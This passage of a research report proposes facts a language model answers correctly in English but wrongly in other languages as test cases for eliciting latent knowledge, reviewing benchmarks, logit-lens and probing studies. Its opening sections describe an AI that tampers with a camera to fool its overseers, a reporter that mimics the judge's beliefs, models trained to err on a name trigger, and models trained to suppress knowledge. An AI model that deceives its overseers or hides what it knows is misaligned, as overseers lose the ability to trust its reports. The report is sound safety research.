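# Facts a Language Model Gets Right in English but Wrong in Other Languages as Tests for Eliciting Latent Knowledge

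## Latent knowledge and the need for cases where the truth is known

A multilingual language model can answer a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. When a user asks LLaMA2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, for the capital of Canada in Chinese, it answers "Toronto". In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) examined the model's computations for this question and found the correct answer, the English word "Ottawa", in the middle layers, which are successive stages of processing between the input and the output.

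A language-divergent fact is one that a model states correctly in one language and wrongly in another when asked equivalent questions. It is an English-only case if the model gets it right in English and wrong in the other language. Facts can also diverge between two languages other than English. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain et al., 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly dates the founding of the organisation Kreeda Bharti when asked in Hindi, but often gets it wrong in Hebrew. Here Hindi is the source language, in which the model has the fact, and Hebrew is the target language, in which someone asks for it.

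Such failures are a nuisance for people who use these models in Hebrew or Chinese, but they may also be useful to AI safety researchers. These researchers want methods for eliciting what a model knows but does not say, and they have trouble testing whether those methods work.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Their running example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to a human judge, then carries them out.

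Some sequences look good because, for example, they end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a tampered camera. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one is gone, the predictor must represent the swap in some form. The human sees only the video, so the developers need a way to train the system to tell them what the video doesn't show.

The obvious approach is to train a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations, on scenes simple enough for humans to be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If the question is whether the diamond is still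 on the pedestal, both reporters answer no after a clumsy theft in full view of the camera. If the diamond is swapped for a perfect fake, the direct translator still answers no, but the human simulator answers yes. The training data contain no correctly labelled scenes like the swap, so training does not favour the translator. If the human labellers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

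*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that formalises this worry. The paper distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one's own beliefs make most probable), and it uses the term "evaluation simulator" rather than "human simulator" because the judge need not be human. The theorem concerns training procedures that reward answers according to the judge's best guess and have no preference among systems that score equally well. Such a procedure may produce an evaluation simulator even if the judge makes no mistakes during training, provided the judge would err in some situation outside training. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also applies only to procedures that assess a system by its behaviour, which is one reason for the interest in methods that examine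 a system's internals.

These papers use "latent" to mean hidden from the person asking. This report uses "latent knowledge" slightly more broadly, to mean information that a model holds but does not report in its answer to the question at hand, whether or not the questioner already has it. Everyone who runs the Canada example already knows the capital of Canada, which is what one wants for a test.

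### Why elicitation methods are hard to score

An elicitation method is any procedure meant to get latent knowledge out of a model, whether by prompting it, training it, or reading or changing its internal states. Suppose a researcher applies a new method to the Chinese question. If it returns "Toronto" again, either the method failed or the model didn't contain the correct answer. If it returns "Ottawa", the method may have elicited the answer, but if it involved training on facts about capitals, that training could have supplied the answer instead. To score the method, the researcher has to know the true answer and also know that the model already had it.

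The first requirement rules out the situations that motivate the problem. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, note that there is no ground truth to measure progress against on questions where human experts struggle. The second requirement is harder to meet. Christiano and colleagues list three conditions for counting a wrong answer as a clear failure to report: the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. LLaMA2's answer "Toronto" seems to meet the first two. Toronto is a Canadian city, so the model seems to have understood which country and what kind of place the question was about, and it is plainly not the capital. The third condition needs separate evidence, and a correct answer in English is the natural candidate.

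Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not have enough examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to bring something about, that they can label with confidence. Nobody thinks LLaMA2 is trying to mislead anyone about Canada, but one of the difficulties they describe applies to this evidence too. A prompt can sometimes change what a model takes to be true as well as what it says, so a model that contradicts in one context what it said in another may not "know better" in either. A Chinese question and an English question are two contexts. The "Ottawa" in the middle layers counts against this reading of the Canada example, but the objection still applies where a researcher has only the two conflicting answers.

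Researchers can create test cases or find them in existing models. To create one, they train a model to hide or misstate something it demonstrably knows. Mallen and colleagues trained models to err systematically when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contains "Alice", so the experimenter controls both the correct answers and when the model fails. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour implanted in this way may sit in one narrow part of the model and be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method under test. They instead used Chinese models that were not built for an experiment, but whose developers had trained them to suppress what they know about censored political topics.

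The other source of cases is failures that nobody intended, which are common. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without intermediate reasoning, the same models could not reliably produce 25–33% of them when asked ordinary questions. A model may be able to complete the sentence saying that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band first played there.

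### Hidden states and the tools that work on them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers (32 in the version of LLaMA2 that Wang and colleagues used), and each layer revises it, partly by using the lists at earlier positions in the text. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. How a layer revises the list depends on the model's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers.

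After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the end of the text into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The spread of those answers is called the response variance. Piratla and colleagues collected a hundred answers per language to the Kreeda Bharti question. In Hindi, the model gave the correct year, 1992, with high confidence, while in other languages its answers were scattered around that year. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has a fact in that language.

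Three tools come up repeatedly in work on latent knowledge. With the first, the logit lens, a researcher takes the hidden state from a middle layer and converts it directly into word predictions, as if that layer were the last. Researchers found "Ottawa" this way. The lens can show only what this conversion can express as a next word, and it works better on some models than on others. Wang and colleagues found that the middle layers of LLaMA2 were mostly in English and fairly easy to follow, while those of BLOOM, another open model, were a less legible mixture of languages.

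A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. In a common form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself stays as it was. A steering vector, by contrast, changes what the model does. It is a direction v that a researcher adds to the hidden states while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, with α setting the strength. To find v, one can subtract the average hidden state over untruthful examples from the average over truthful ones. Casademunt and colleagues used a difference of averages like this, and tuned the strength and the layer on a few practice questions.

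### Stored facts and active facts

LLaMA2's weights contain whatever lets the model answer "Ottawa" in English, even when the model is translating a recipe or not running at all. A fact held in the weights this way is stored, while a fact is active when the hidden states the model computes for a particular prompt carry it. A correct English answer shows that the fact is stored, but not that it was active while the model was working on the Chinese question. A good deal of the published evidence for "hidden" knowledge also leaves open whether the knowledge was active.

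Calderon and colleagues, for instance, test whether a model has stored a fact by giving it the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would come, and checking whether it supplies the answer in more than half of the gradable attempts. A pass means the weights hold the fact, but it gives little evidence of what the hidden states contain when the model answers a different question incorrectly.

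The same applies to recovering a fact through another language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) took facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested and asked models about them in the others. Letting a model reason first in the language of the question raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Letting it consider where the fact came from and then reason in a language of its choice raised accuracy by about 15 points, with the same amount of computation. So the models had stored many facts that their direct answers missed. But reasoning in another language produces new hidden states, and the hidden states behind the direct answer may never have contained the fact.

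Even a probe does not always settle whether a model knows an answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Averaged over three models, scores from a probe beat scores from the model's own output probabilities by 40% in relative terms. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. However, the probe worked on hidden states computed with the candidate answer already in the input, so it picked up something closer to recognition. The result does not show whether the right answer was active while the model was generating wrong ones.

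Prompting, translation and further training can all elicit facts that are stored but not active. A probe or a logit lens on the hidden states of a wrong answer can recover the fact only if it was active there, so a fair test would not count a failure against either tool when the fact was inactive.

### The proposal

Language-divergent facts could serve as the missing test cases. A researcher asks a model each factual question many times in English and many times in the target language, and keeps the questions it reliably gets right in English and wrong in the target language. The researcher then applies an elicitation method to the model as it answers in the target language, and checks the result against the English answer. Nobody appears to have published a benchmark that does this. Existing experiments on such facts are mostly meant to explain or repair the multilingual failures.

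The strongest argument for using these facts as tests is that the English answer can establish both what is true and whether the model knows it. Checking the answer against a reference work confirms that it is true. The answer is also evidence that the model has the fact, because the same model, with the same weights, produced it. Getting the answer requires no access to the model's internals and no theory of machine belief.

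The cases are also numerous. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. For questions about particular regions, it reports that the share a model answers correctly in English but incorrectly in the original language ranges from 9.3% to 57.5% across models. These are presumably shares of the questions the model gets right in English, since 57.5% can hardly be a share of all the regional questions. No model's accuracy in English exceeded its accuracy in the original language by more than 11 points, so at least another 46.5% would have to be right in the original language and wrong in English, and the total would pass 100%. Lucky guesses among the four options also inflate the reported shares. Even so, the low end would leave thousands of candidates per model in a collection of this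 size. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, do better on regional questions in the original language than in English. For those models, the researcher can use the original language as the source instead.

Finally, errors such as answering "Toronto" instead of "Ottawa" arise from ordinary training, so a method that recovers the right answer cannot be picking up traces of an experimenter's fine-tuning. Researchers could also run the same test on each new multilingual model as it comes out, since they would not have to train a special model to make these errors.

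## How to find facts a model knows in one language and misses in another

To find language-divergent facts, a researcher asks the model the same question in two languages, marks each answer, and labels the question by the result: right in both languages, right only in English, right only in the other language, or wrong in both. LLaMA2, for example, gets the capital of Canada right only in English. Many questions get the wrong label, and most of the work is in excluding them.

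### The four-way split

Romanou and colleagues sort answers this way in INCLUDE-2.0 (November 2026). They collected questions from school exams, professional certifications and licensing tests, and translated them into English with GPT-5.5. Each prompt names the country the question comes from. The table shows the percentage of regional questions with each outcome, averaged over languages, for five of the 24 models. The paper reports the two middle columns, and the outer two follow from each model's accuracy by subtraction.

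| Model | Both right | English only | Original language only | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2 | 4.4 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3 | 3.8 | 13.6 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 53.2 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.9 | 24.0 | 13.0 | 43.1 |

Not all English-only results reflect knowledge. A model that picks among four options at random, separately in each language, is right only in English 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 of the time and wrong in both languages 9/16 of the time, a ratio of one to three. If GPT-5.5 had guessed at random on every question it got wrong in both languages, guessing would have produced English-only results on about 6.3% of questions, more than the 4.4% observed. Some of those errors are surely mistaken beliefs, which lead to the same wrong option in both languages, but guessing could still account for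 a large part of GPT-5.5's English-only results. For Llama 3.1-8B, by the same calculation, guessing explains at most about 14 of the 24 points, so many of its English-only results probably reflect knowledge.

Sometimes a model also answers correctly only in English because it has trouble with the other language rather than with the fact. Romanou and colleagues checked this with questions whose answers do not depend on any region, such as mathematics and physics. Averaged across languages, GPT-5.5 missed 10.7% of the regional questions that it had got right in English, and 12.1% of the region-independent ones. Across all the models, the regional figure was at most 5.8 percentage points higher than the region-independent one. A model that fails a mathematics question in Twi may not have understood it, and the same may be true of a history question. In that case, the failure does not meet Christiano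 and colleagues' first condition, that the model understands what it is being asked.

### Questions tied to one language

With exam questions, we can't tell which language a model learned the answer in. To build *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) instead used Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, assuming that a model has read about those topics mostly in that language. For instance, only the German Wikipedia has an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

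They took a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia and sampled 100 such articles per language, each with at least 200 characters and 100 views that year. Gemini wrote a question and an answer from the first ten sentences. Human annotators removed questions that gave away their answer or concerned general knowledge, and added context that a reader elsewhere would lack, so that "Ambev" became "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". Other annotators then corrected machine translations of the questions and dropped those that did not work in translation, such as questions about the meaning of a word. This left 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

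The benchmark's overall score is the share of cases in which a model is right in both the source and the target language. The transfer score is the same share, counting only questions the model gets right in the source language. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 41.6% overall and 65.0% on transfer. *ECLeKTic*, Google's blog post about the benchmark (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), gives 52.6% and 77.0% for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining 23%, which the model got right in the source language but wrong in the target language, are candidate language-divergent facts. Few of them can be English-only cases, though, because only 39 of the 384 questions come from English articles.

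In ECLeKTic, Goldman and colleagues also put the original passage into the prompt, in its source language, and asked the question in the target language. Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered correctly in both languages 94.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% without the passage, so it could nearly always understand the question and express the answer. A researcher could run this check on every candidate fact and discard those the model still gets wrong with the passage in the prompt.

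Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tied facts to languages through countries. They paired 13 languages with one country each, Arabic with Saudi Arabia and Nepali with Nepal, for example, and asked which country a city, artist, politician or festival belongs to. The benchmark's advertised 10,000 facts are about 800 questions in 13 languages. For each model they computed a, the error rate when the question is in the language of the country concerned, and n, the error rate when it is in any other language. Their two scores are

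recall = 3/2 × (1/(a + n + 1) − 1/3)

transfer = 2 × (1/(|a − n| + 1) − 1/2).

The recall and transfer scores both equal 1 for a model that makes no errors. Llama-3-70B, the best of the 14 models, had error rates of a = 2.4% and n = 9.9%, which give scores of 0.835 for recall and 0.862 for transfer. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama in the comparison, had error rates of a = 35% and n = 66%.

These scores describe a model but do not identify test cases. A model with a 40% error rate in both kinds of language gets a perfect transfer score, even if it is wrong about different facts in each. The lower error rate in a country's own language may also be partly due to guessing. A model that doesn't recognise an artist's name might well guess Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic which country he is from. Counting how often the model gives that answer in Arabic for people from other countries would test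 this.

### Facts that are missing in English

In Aggarwal and colleagues' leading example, several models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili. Goldman and Shaham describe a similar case in which a model could date the Sarwadharma inscription from eastern Java to 1269 when asked in Indonesian, but knew less about it in Chinese or German. Facts from articles that exist only in Japanese are also hard to transfer, though Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred them better to Chinese, which shares characters with Japanese, than to other languages.

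The pattern also holds across large sets of questions. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, translated multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests into English, using between 1,060 and 1,466 questions per language. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 78.1% of the Korean questions right in Korean and 67.6% in English. Both it and GPT-4o-mini did better in the original language for all three sets. The two open models, from Mistral and Meta, also did better in Chinese and Korean, but did better in English on the Arabic questions. On INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues compared how often each model was right only in the original language with how often it was right only in English, separately for every language. For the four commercial models, 208 of the 210 statistically significant differences favoured the original language.

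Part of this advantage may come from the translations. Kang and Kim used Google's translation service, and humans did not check all of GPT-5.5's English versions in INCLUDE-2.0. If a bad translation makes the model miss a question in English that it would otherwise get right in both languages, the model seems not to know the fact in English. Translation errors cannot easily make a fact look known only in English in INCLUDE-2.0, because the non-English questions are the originals. So the 4.4% for GPT-5.5 is less likely to be inflated by translation errors than the 11.6%. In a benchmark that translates English questions into other languages, the English-only figure is the one more likely to be inflated.

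### What spoils a label

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compares human and machine translations of the same questions, drawn from a set of 500 on local topics for each of 31 languages. The 11 models tested scored 2% to 34% lower on the machine translations than on the human ones. A researcher who used machine translations to label which facts a model misses would count some of that drop as missing knowledge.

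A model can misread a name and get a fact wrong even when the question is translated correctly. When Aggarwal and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B in English where Dijon is, it answered France. When they asked in Hindi, with the name in Devanagari script, it took Dijon for "De Janeiro" and answered Brazil. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested how common this problem is on 2,619 facts from KLAR, a collection in 17 languages. They had 12 models translate the names in each fact and also answer questions about it. Models rarely got a fact right in both languages of a pair if they could translate neither the subject's name nor the answer between them. Across language pairs, the correlation between translating subjects' names correctly and answering consistently was above 0.7 for every model.

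The Dijon question is a debatable test case. Llama-3-70B has the fact, but in Hindi it was answering about another city, so it is hard to say that it knew its answer was wrong. The safest course is to ask the model to translate each name first and put the questions whose names it mistranslates in a separate group, because an elicitation method that does well on that group may only be good at reading names.

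Marking the answers also introduces errors. Hupkes and Bogoychev count an answer only if, after some cleanup, it exactly matches an entry on a list of accepted answers. Their annotators added equivalents, such as "four" alongside "4", but a correct answer in a form they didn't list still counts as wrong. The chat models they tested often departed from the required format, especially in English. This may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24 points lower in English than in the local languages, a gap about four times as large as any other model's. In ECLeKTic, where another model judges the answers, Claude did not stand out in this way.

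A model used as a judge can mark correct answers wrong by relying on its own knowledge. When Aggarwal and colleagues tried Llama-3-70B as a judge, they gave it an exercise in which the context falsely stated that Catherine the Great lives in India. Another model had correctly followed the context, but the judge marked its answer wrong because she lived in Russia. This is especially risky here because the judge may have language-divergent facts too. If it gets a fact right in English but not in Hebrew, it could reject a correct Hebrew answer and create a false English-only case. Goldman and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their judge the Wikipedia passage, translated into the language of the question.

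### Selecting cases from repeated answers

Even with perfect translations and marking, sampling can make a fact look English-only by chance. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in both English and the target language. If a researcher asks once in each language, the chance of a right answer in English and a wrong one in the target language is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Out of 10,000 such facts, about 2,500 would look English-only.

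Asking ten times in each language and setting strict thresholds nearly removes the problem. Suppose a fact must get at least nine right answers in English and at most one in the target language. If the model is right half the time in both languages, the chance of meeting each condition is (10 + 1)/1,024, or about 1.1%. The chance of meeting both is about 0.01%, so roughly one of the 10,000 facts would meet both by chance.

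The ten-question rule still selects most real cases. If a model is right about a fact 95% of the time in English and 5% of the time in the target language, the fact passes with a probability of 84%. Suppose a collection has 200 facts like that and 3,000 on which the model is right half the time in both languages. Asking one question in each language would select about 180 real cases and 750 false ones, so four out of five selected facts would be false cases. The ten-question rule would select about 167 real cases and probably no false ones.

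However, repetition only helps against chance errors. A mistranslated question will fail all ten times, and so will a correct answer that is missing from the list of accepted answers. The ten answers should therefore come from several wordings of the question, and multiple-choice options should be reordered in case the model tends to pick the second one. The model also has to sample its answers. Aggarwal and colleagues and Hupkes and Bogoychev set it to always choose the most probable token, which makes results easy to reproduce but means that repeating a prompt adds almost nothing.

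The answers used to select a case cannot also be used to score an elicitation method. Suppose the model gets a fact right 30% of the time in the target language. About 15% of the time, it will by chance give at most one right answer in ten, and the fact will meet the target-language half of the selection rule. On the next ten questions, the model will be right about three times on average. If the researcher applied a method in between and compared the new answers with the old, accuracy would seem to have risen from 10% or less to about 30%, even though the method did nothing. To avoid this, the researcher can select cases on one set of answers, then draw new answers with and without the method and compare only those new sets.

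### Removing facts from the training data

Even a well-selected case does not show where the model learned the fact. ECLeKTic infers this from Wikipedia, but a topic without a French article may still appear on French websites. Oji, Braun and colleagues controlled the training data instead in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (September 2026).

They took a small English-trained model with 572 million parameters and continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text. For 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, they made a version of the Persian text without any sentence that mentions the fact's subject, which removed 8.5% of the text. They then tested, in English and in Persian, whether the model rated the correct answer as more probable than four wrong ones. They chose plausible wrong answers, such as other Iranian cities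 for an Iranian's birthplace.

Of the facts the model got right in English, it also got 59.7% right in Persian when trained on the full Persian text, but only 39.9% when the facts had been removed from that text. Removing a similar number of unrelated sentences did not lower the score, so the drop came from the missing facts rather than the smaller amount of text. Removing only the sentences that contain both the subject and the answer lowered the score less, to 48.9%, probably because the model could pick up the connection from neighbouring sentences.

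The figures imply that the model got 155 of the 500 facts (31%) right in English and wrong in Persian. The researchers know that the model never read about the subjects of these facts in Persian, which nobody can say about GPT-5.5. But the labels come from a single choice among five options, and lucky guesses are common. A model trained only on Persian picked the right answer in English 32.8% of the time, well above the 20% expected from blind guessing. When the wrong answers were chosen at random instead of for plausibility, the transfer figure rose from 39.9% to 49.9%, presumably because the model could more often find the right answer through general associations, such as Persian names with Iranian cities.

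Researchers can also add facts instead of removing them. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) uses facts about events that took place at least six months after a model's training data ends, such as the result of a match. Researchers train the model on these facts in one language and then ask about them in others. Both approaches make it far more certain which language a fact was learned from than Wikipedia does, but they require specially trained models. It would make sense to calibrate a method on a small set of these controlled facts first, then apply it to the far more numerous natural ones.

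### Whether consistency training is using up the cases

Developers want their models to give the same answer in every language, and if they succeed, the test cases will disappear. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, June 2026) gives some idea of how far training can achieve this. The team generated about 100,000 candidate facts from Wikidata, a public database, and filtered them down to 58,807, each written as a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. They then compared four training methods on two models with about 7 billion parameters each: OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, and Qwen 2.5, which is more multilingual.

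Before this training, OLMo 2 answered 1.7% of the test facts correctly in all 12 languages, and Qwen 2.5 answered 5.3%. The most effective method on this measure, which trains a model to give similar probabilities to the same options in different languages, raised the figures to 6.4% and 11.8%. These figures are low partly because a fact counts only if the model gets it right in all 12 languages. If a model answered 90% of the facts correctly in each language, and its errors in different languages were independent, it would answer only 28% correctly in all 12.

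The gains also depended on the type of question. When Qwen 2.5 had to write its own answer instead of choosing one, the method that had done best on consistency made almost no difference. Another method, which rewards correct answers in each language and adds a bonus if all 12 answers are correct, raised accuracy on these questions from 47.7% to 57.1% in the languages used for training and from 35.8% to 44.0% in other languages. This kind of training is slowly and unevenly reducing the number of facts these models get right in one language and wrong in another.

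General progress may matter more. Gemini's transfer score on ECLeKTic rose from 65% to 77% in one generation, and English-only answers are already rare among the strongest models on INCLUDE-2.0. Size alone doesn't seem to close the gap. Goldman and colleagues found that transfer in the Qwen 2.5 family hardly improved beyond 14 billion parameters, and Romanou and colleagues found that the gap between English and the original languages did not reliably narrow as open models got larger. With the strongest models, researchers will probably have to rely more on facts the models miss in English. They will also have to leave out any fact that a developer has used for consistency training, since the model may have learned the answer in the target language that way.

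## Where the right answer is lost inside the model

When someone asks LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model could retrieve "Ottawa" but fail to translate it into Chinese, or fail to retrieve it at all. A probe or a logit lens can find the answer only in the first case.

### One question, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues built the KLAR collection to study this. It contains 2,619 facts of 20 kinds, such as capitals, continents and religions. GPT-3.5 translated the question templates from English, and the team checked the translations by hand or by translating them back. They left out relations with several right answers, such as which country borders another. Every question ends with "The answer is:", so the hidden state at the final colon is the natural place to look for the answer. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 in 12 of the collection's 17 languages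 and a 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM in seven. English makes up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training text and 31.3% of BLOOM's.

At each layer, the team used the logit lens to see how high the correct answer ranked among all the words the model could produce, both in the language of the question and in English. When LLaMA2 answers correctly, neither word ranks high in the early layers, and both start to rise at about layer 12 of 32. At layer 28, the English word starts to fall, while the word in the question's language keeps rising until it ranks first. BLOOM shows the same pattern, with both words starting to rise at about layer 15 and the English word starting to fall at layer 19.

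To find out what the model does in each stretch, the team compared hidden states for pairs of questions in different languages. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Hidden states for questions about different relations, such as the capital of Canada in one language and the official language of Spain in another, become less similar at around layer 9, which suggests that the model has begun to identify the kind of fact required. Those for questions about the same relation but different countries become less similar from layer 12 in LLaMA2, as it retrieves a particular answer. For the same question in two languages, similarity peaks at around 0.8 in the middle layers and falls sharply only at layer 28.

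LLaMA2 seems to answer the Chinese question about Canada by processing the relation ("capital of"), retrieving the answer in a form it shares across languages, and then translating that answer into Chinese. Because this shared form leans towards English, the logit lens shows the word "Ottawa" partway through the computation, even though the question and answer are both in Chinese. In BLOOM, English words are a less reliable sign of what the model has retrieved.

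### The last layers and a way around them

The same team then looked at facts the model gets right only in English. On average, the right answer rises through the middle layers much as it does when the model answers correctly. As the model switches to the target language, a wrong answer in that language overtakes it. For example, when the researchers asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of West Germany, or in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, the right answer in English ranked first in the later middle layers, but the model still answered wrongly.

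These results are averages and selected examples, so we can't use them to determine what share of the errors arise late. An average rank can improve a lot even if the right answer comes first in only some cases.

Stronger evidence comes from a repair. If the last layers spoil the answer, it should help to skip them. Let *hₙ* be the hidden state at some layer *n* and *h_N* the hidden state at the last layer. For each language, the team estimated a matrix *W* and a vector *b* such that

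*h_N* ≈ *W hₙ* + *b*,

using 25 facts per relation that the model already got right in that language. To answer a new question, they ran the model up to layer *n*, computed *W hₙ* + *b* and converted the result into words, so that the layers in between played no part. They settled on layer 30 for LLaMA2 and layer 21 for BLOOM. The table gives average accuracy across languages, in per cent, for this shortcut and for three alternatives.

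| Method | LLaMA2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 71.5 | 43.2 |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 25 facts per relation and language | 72.3 | 31.7 |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9 | 28.0 |
| Reading the top words with the logit lens and translating them | 13.9 | 15.7 |

The shortcut removed about 16% of LLaMA2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's, after subtracting any right answers it turned wrong. The test included the facts used to fit the shortcut, but the model already got those right, so they can't have added to the gain. The errors included facts the models don't know in any language. The shortcut can hardly fix those, so it probably fixes a larger share of the errors on facts the models get right only in English.

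The shortcut is one fixed formula per language, fitted only to questions that the model got right, so it was not given the answers to the questions that the model got wrong. This matters for testing elicitation methods because, if the shortcut turns "Toronto" into "Ottawa", the information that distinguishes the two must already have been in the hidden state at layer 30. The argument is weaker for relations with few possible answers, such as continents, where a formula that favours common answers would sometimes be right.

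The 13.9% in the last row is a poor measure of what the logit lens can find. The team read the words at the same layers as the shortcut used. By layer 30, the English word has been declining for two layers, and the Chinese word may not have appeared yet. The lens also shows only single tokens, and a translation service can't reliably translate a fragment of a city's name. The lens might do far better a few layers earlier, so anyone testing it would have to choose the layer using separate practice questions.

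### Errors in which the English answer never appears

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, sorted individual errors instead of averaging over them. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts of ten kinds in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, using unfinished sentences such as "The official language in Canada is" as prompts. The model completed 21.3% of the non-English sentences correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the logit lens ranked the right answer in English first at layer 21 of 28.

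An error of the first kind is a late-loss case, in which the answer was active in the middle layers but the model lost it on the way to the output. In a non-retrieval case, the model has stored the fact but never makes it active while working on the question. The 78.3% combines non-retrieval cases with errors on facts that the model may not have stored at all. The percentages cover all 1,877 errors in the five non-English languages, whether or not the model knows the fact in English. Often it doesn't know the fact in English either, since it completed only 61% of the English sentences correctly on the half of the data set aside for testing.

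If the 61% figure holds for the whole set, about 920 of the 2,385 non-English prompts concern facts that the model gets wrong in English. In the extreme case, all 920 are errors with no English answer in the middle layers. Removing them leaves about 950 errors on facts the model knows in English, and 407 of these (43%) are late-loss cases. Late-loss cases therefore probably make up between 22% and 43% of such errors.

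Even that range depends on the choice of layer. The right English answer comes first in 12% of the errors at layer 20 and in 51% at layer 26. Lu and colleagues also counted a token as right if it formed any part of the answer, which lets some chance matches through. The lens misses answers too. At layer 21, it showed no English answer for 123 (24%) of the 508 non-English prompts that the model completed correctly. The model clearly retrieved those facts, perhaps at a later layer or in a form that the lens doesn't show as an English word. So the absence of "Ottawa" from the lens is only moderate evidence that the model didn't retrieve it.

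Other evidence suggests that retrieval often fails when the question is not in English. The word for the relation, such as "religion", is the top-ranked word at layer 16, just before the model retrieves the answer, in 43.3% of cases for English prompts and 32.7% for other languages. The team also switched off the five attention heads (components that copy information from earlier positions in the text) that mattered most for each kind of fact in English. This did a lot of damage to non-English answers that had been right. Where the model had been wrong and no English answer had appeared inside it, switching off the heads made almost no difference, even to the score of the right answer, so they were apparently contributing nothing.

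Wang and colleagues call the switch to the target language the main point of failure, while most of the errors that Lu and colleagues counted seem to arise earlier. The studies seem to disagree partly because Wang and colleagues looked only at facts the models knew in English. Their task was also easier for their larger model, LLaMA2, which answered 71% of its questions correctly, compared with only 21% for Llama-3.2-3B. And since an average can look like late loss even when many individual cases aren't, many of the errors they studied could still be non-retrieval. It seems safest to assume that both kinds of error are common and that the mix depends on the model, the language and how the question is asked.

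Von Rad and colleagues summarise research of this kind similarly, saying that the model fails either to convert the question into the shared form or to convert the answer out of it. Misreading a name is a failure of the first kind. When Llama-3-70B took Dijon for "De Janeiro", it may have retrieved facts correctly, but about the wrong city. Liu and colleagues found that telling models more about the names in a question made their answers more consistent across languages, apparently by moving the models' internal representations of the names closer to those of their English counterparts.

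### Repairing each kind of error

Lu and colleagues then tried to repair the two kinds of error separately. For late-loss cases, they first checked whether the model could produce the missing words. It got 56.1% right when asked to translate the answers from English, compared with 21.3% when completing facts. Both tasks rely on the same late layers, but the activity in those layers was only partly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. They took this to mean that the model has a better way of translating than the one it uses when recalling facts.

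To push it towards the better way, they computed a steering vector. Let *T* be a set of translation prompts, *C* a set of fact prompts, and *h_p*^(ℓ) the hidden state at layer ℓ and the last position of prompt *p*. The translation difference vector is

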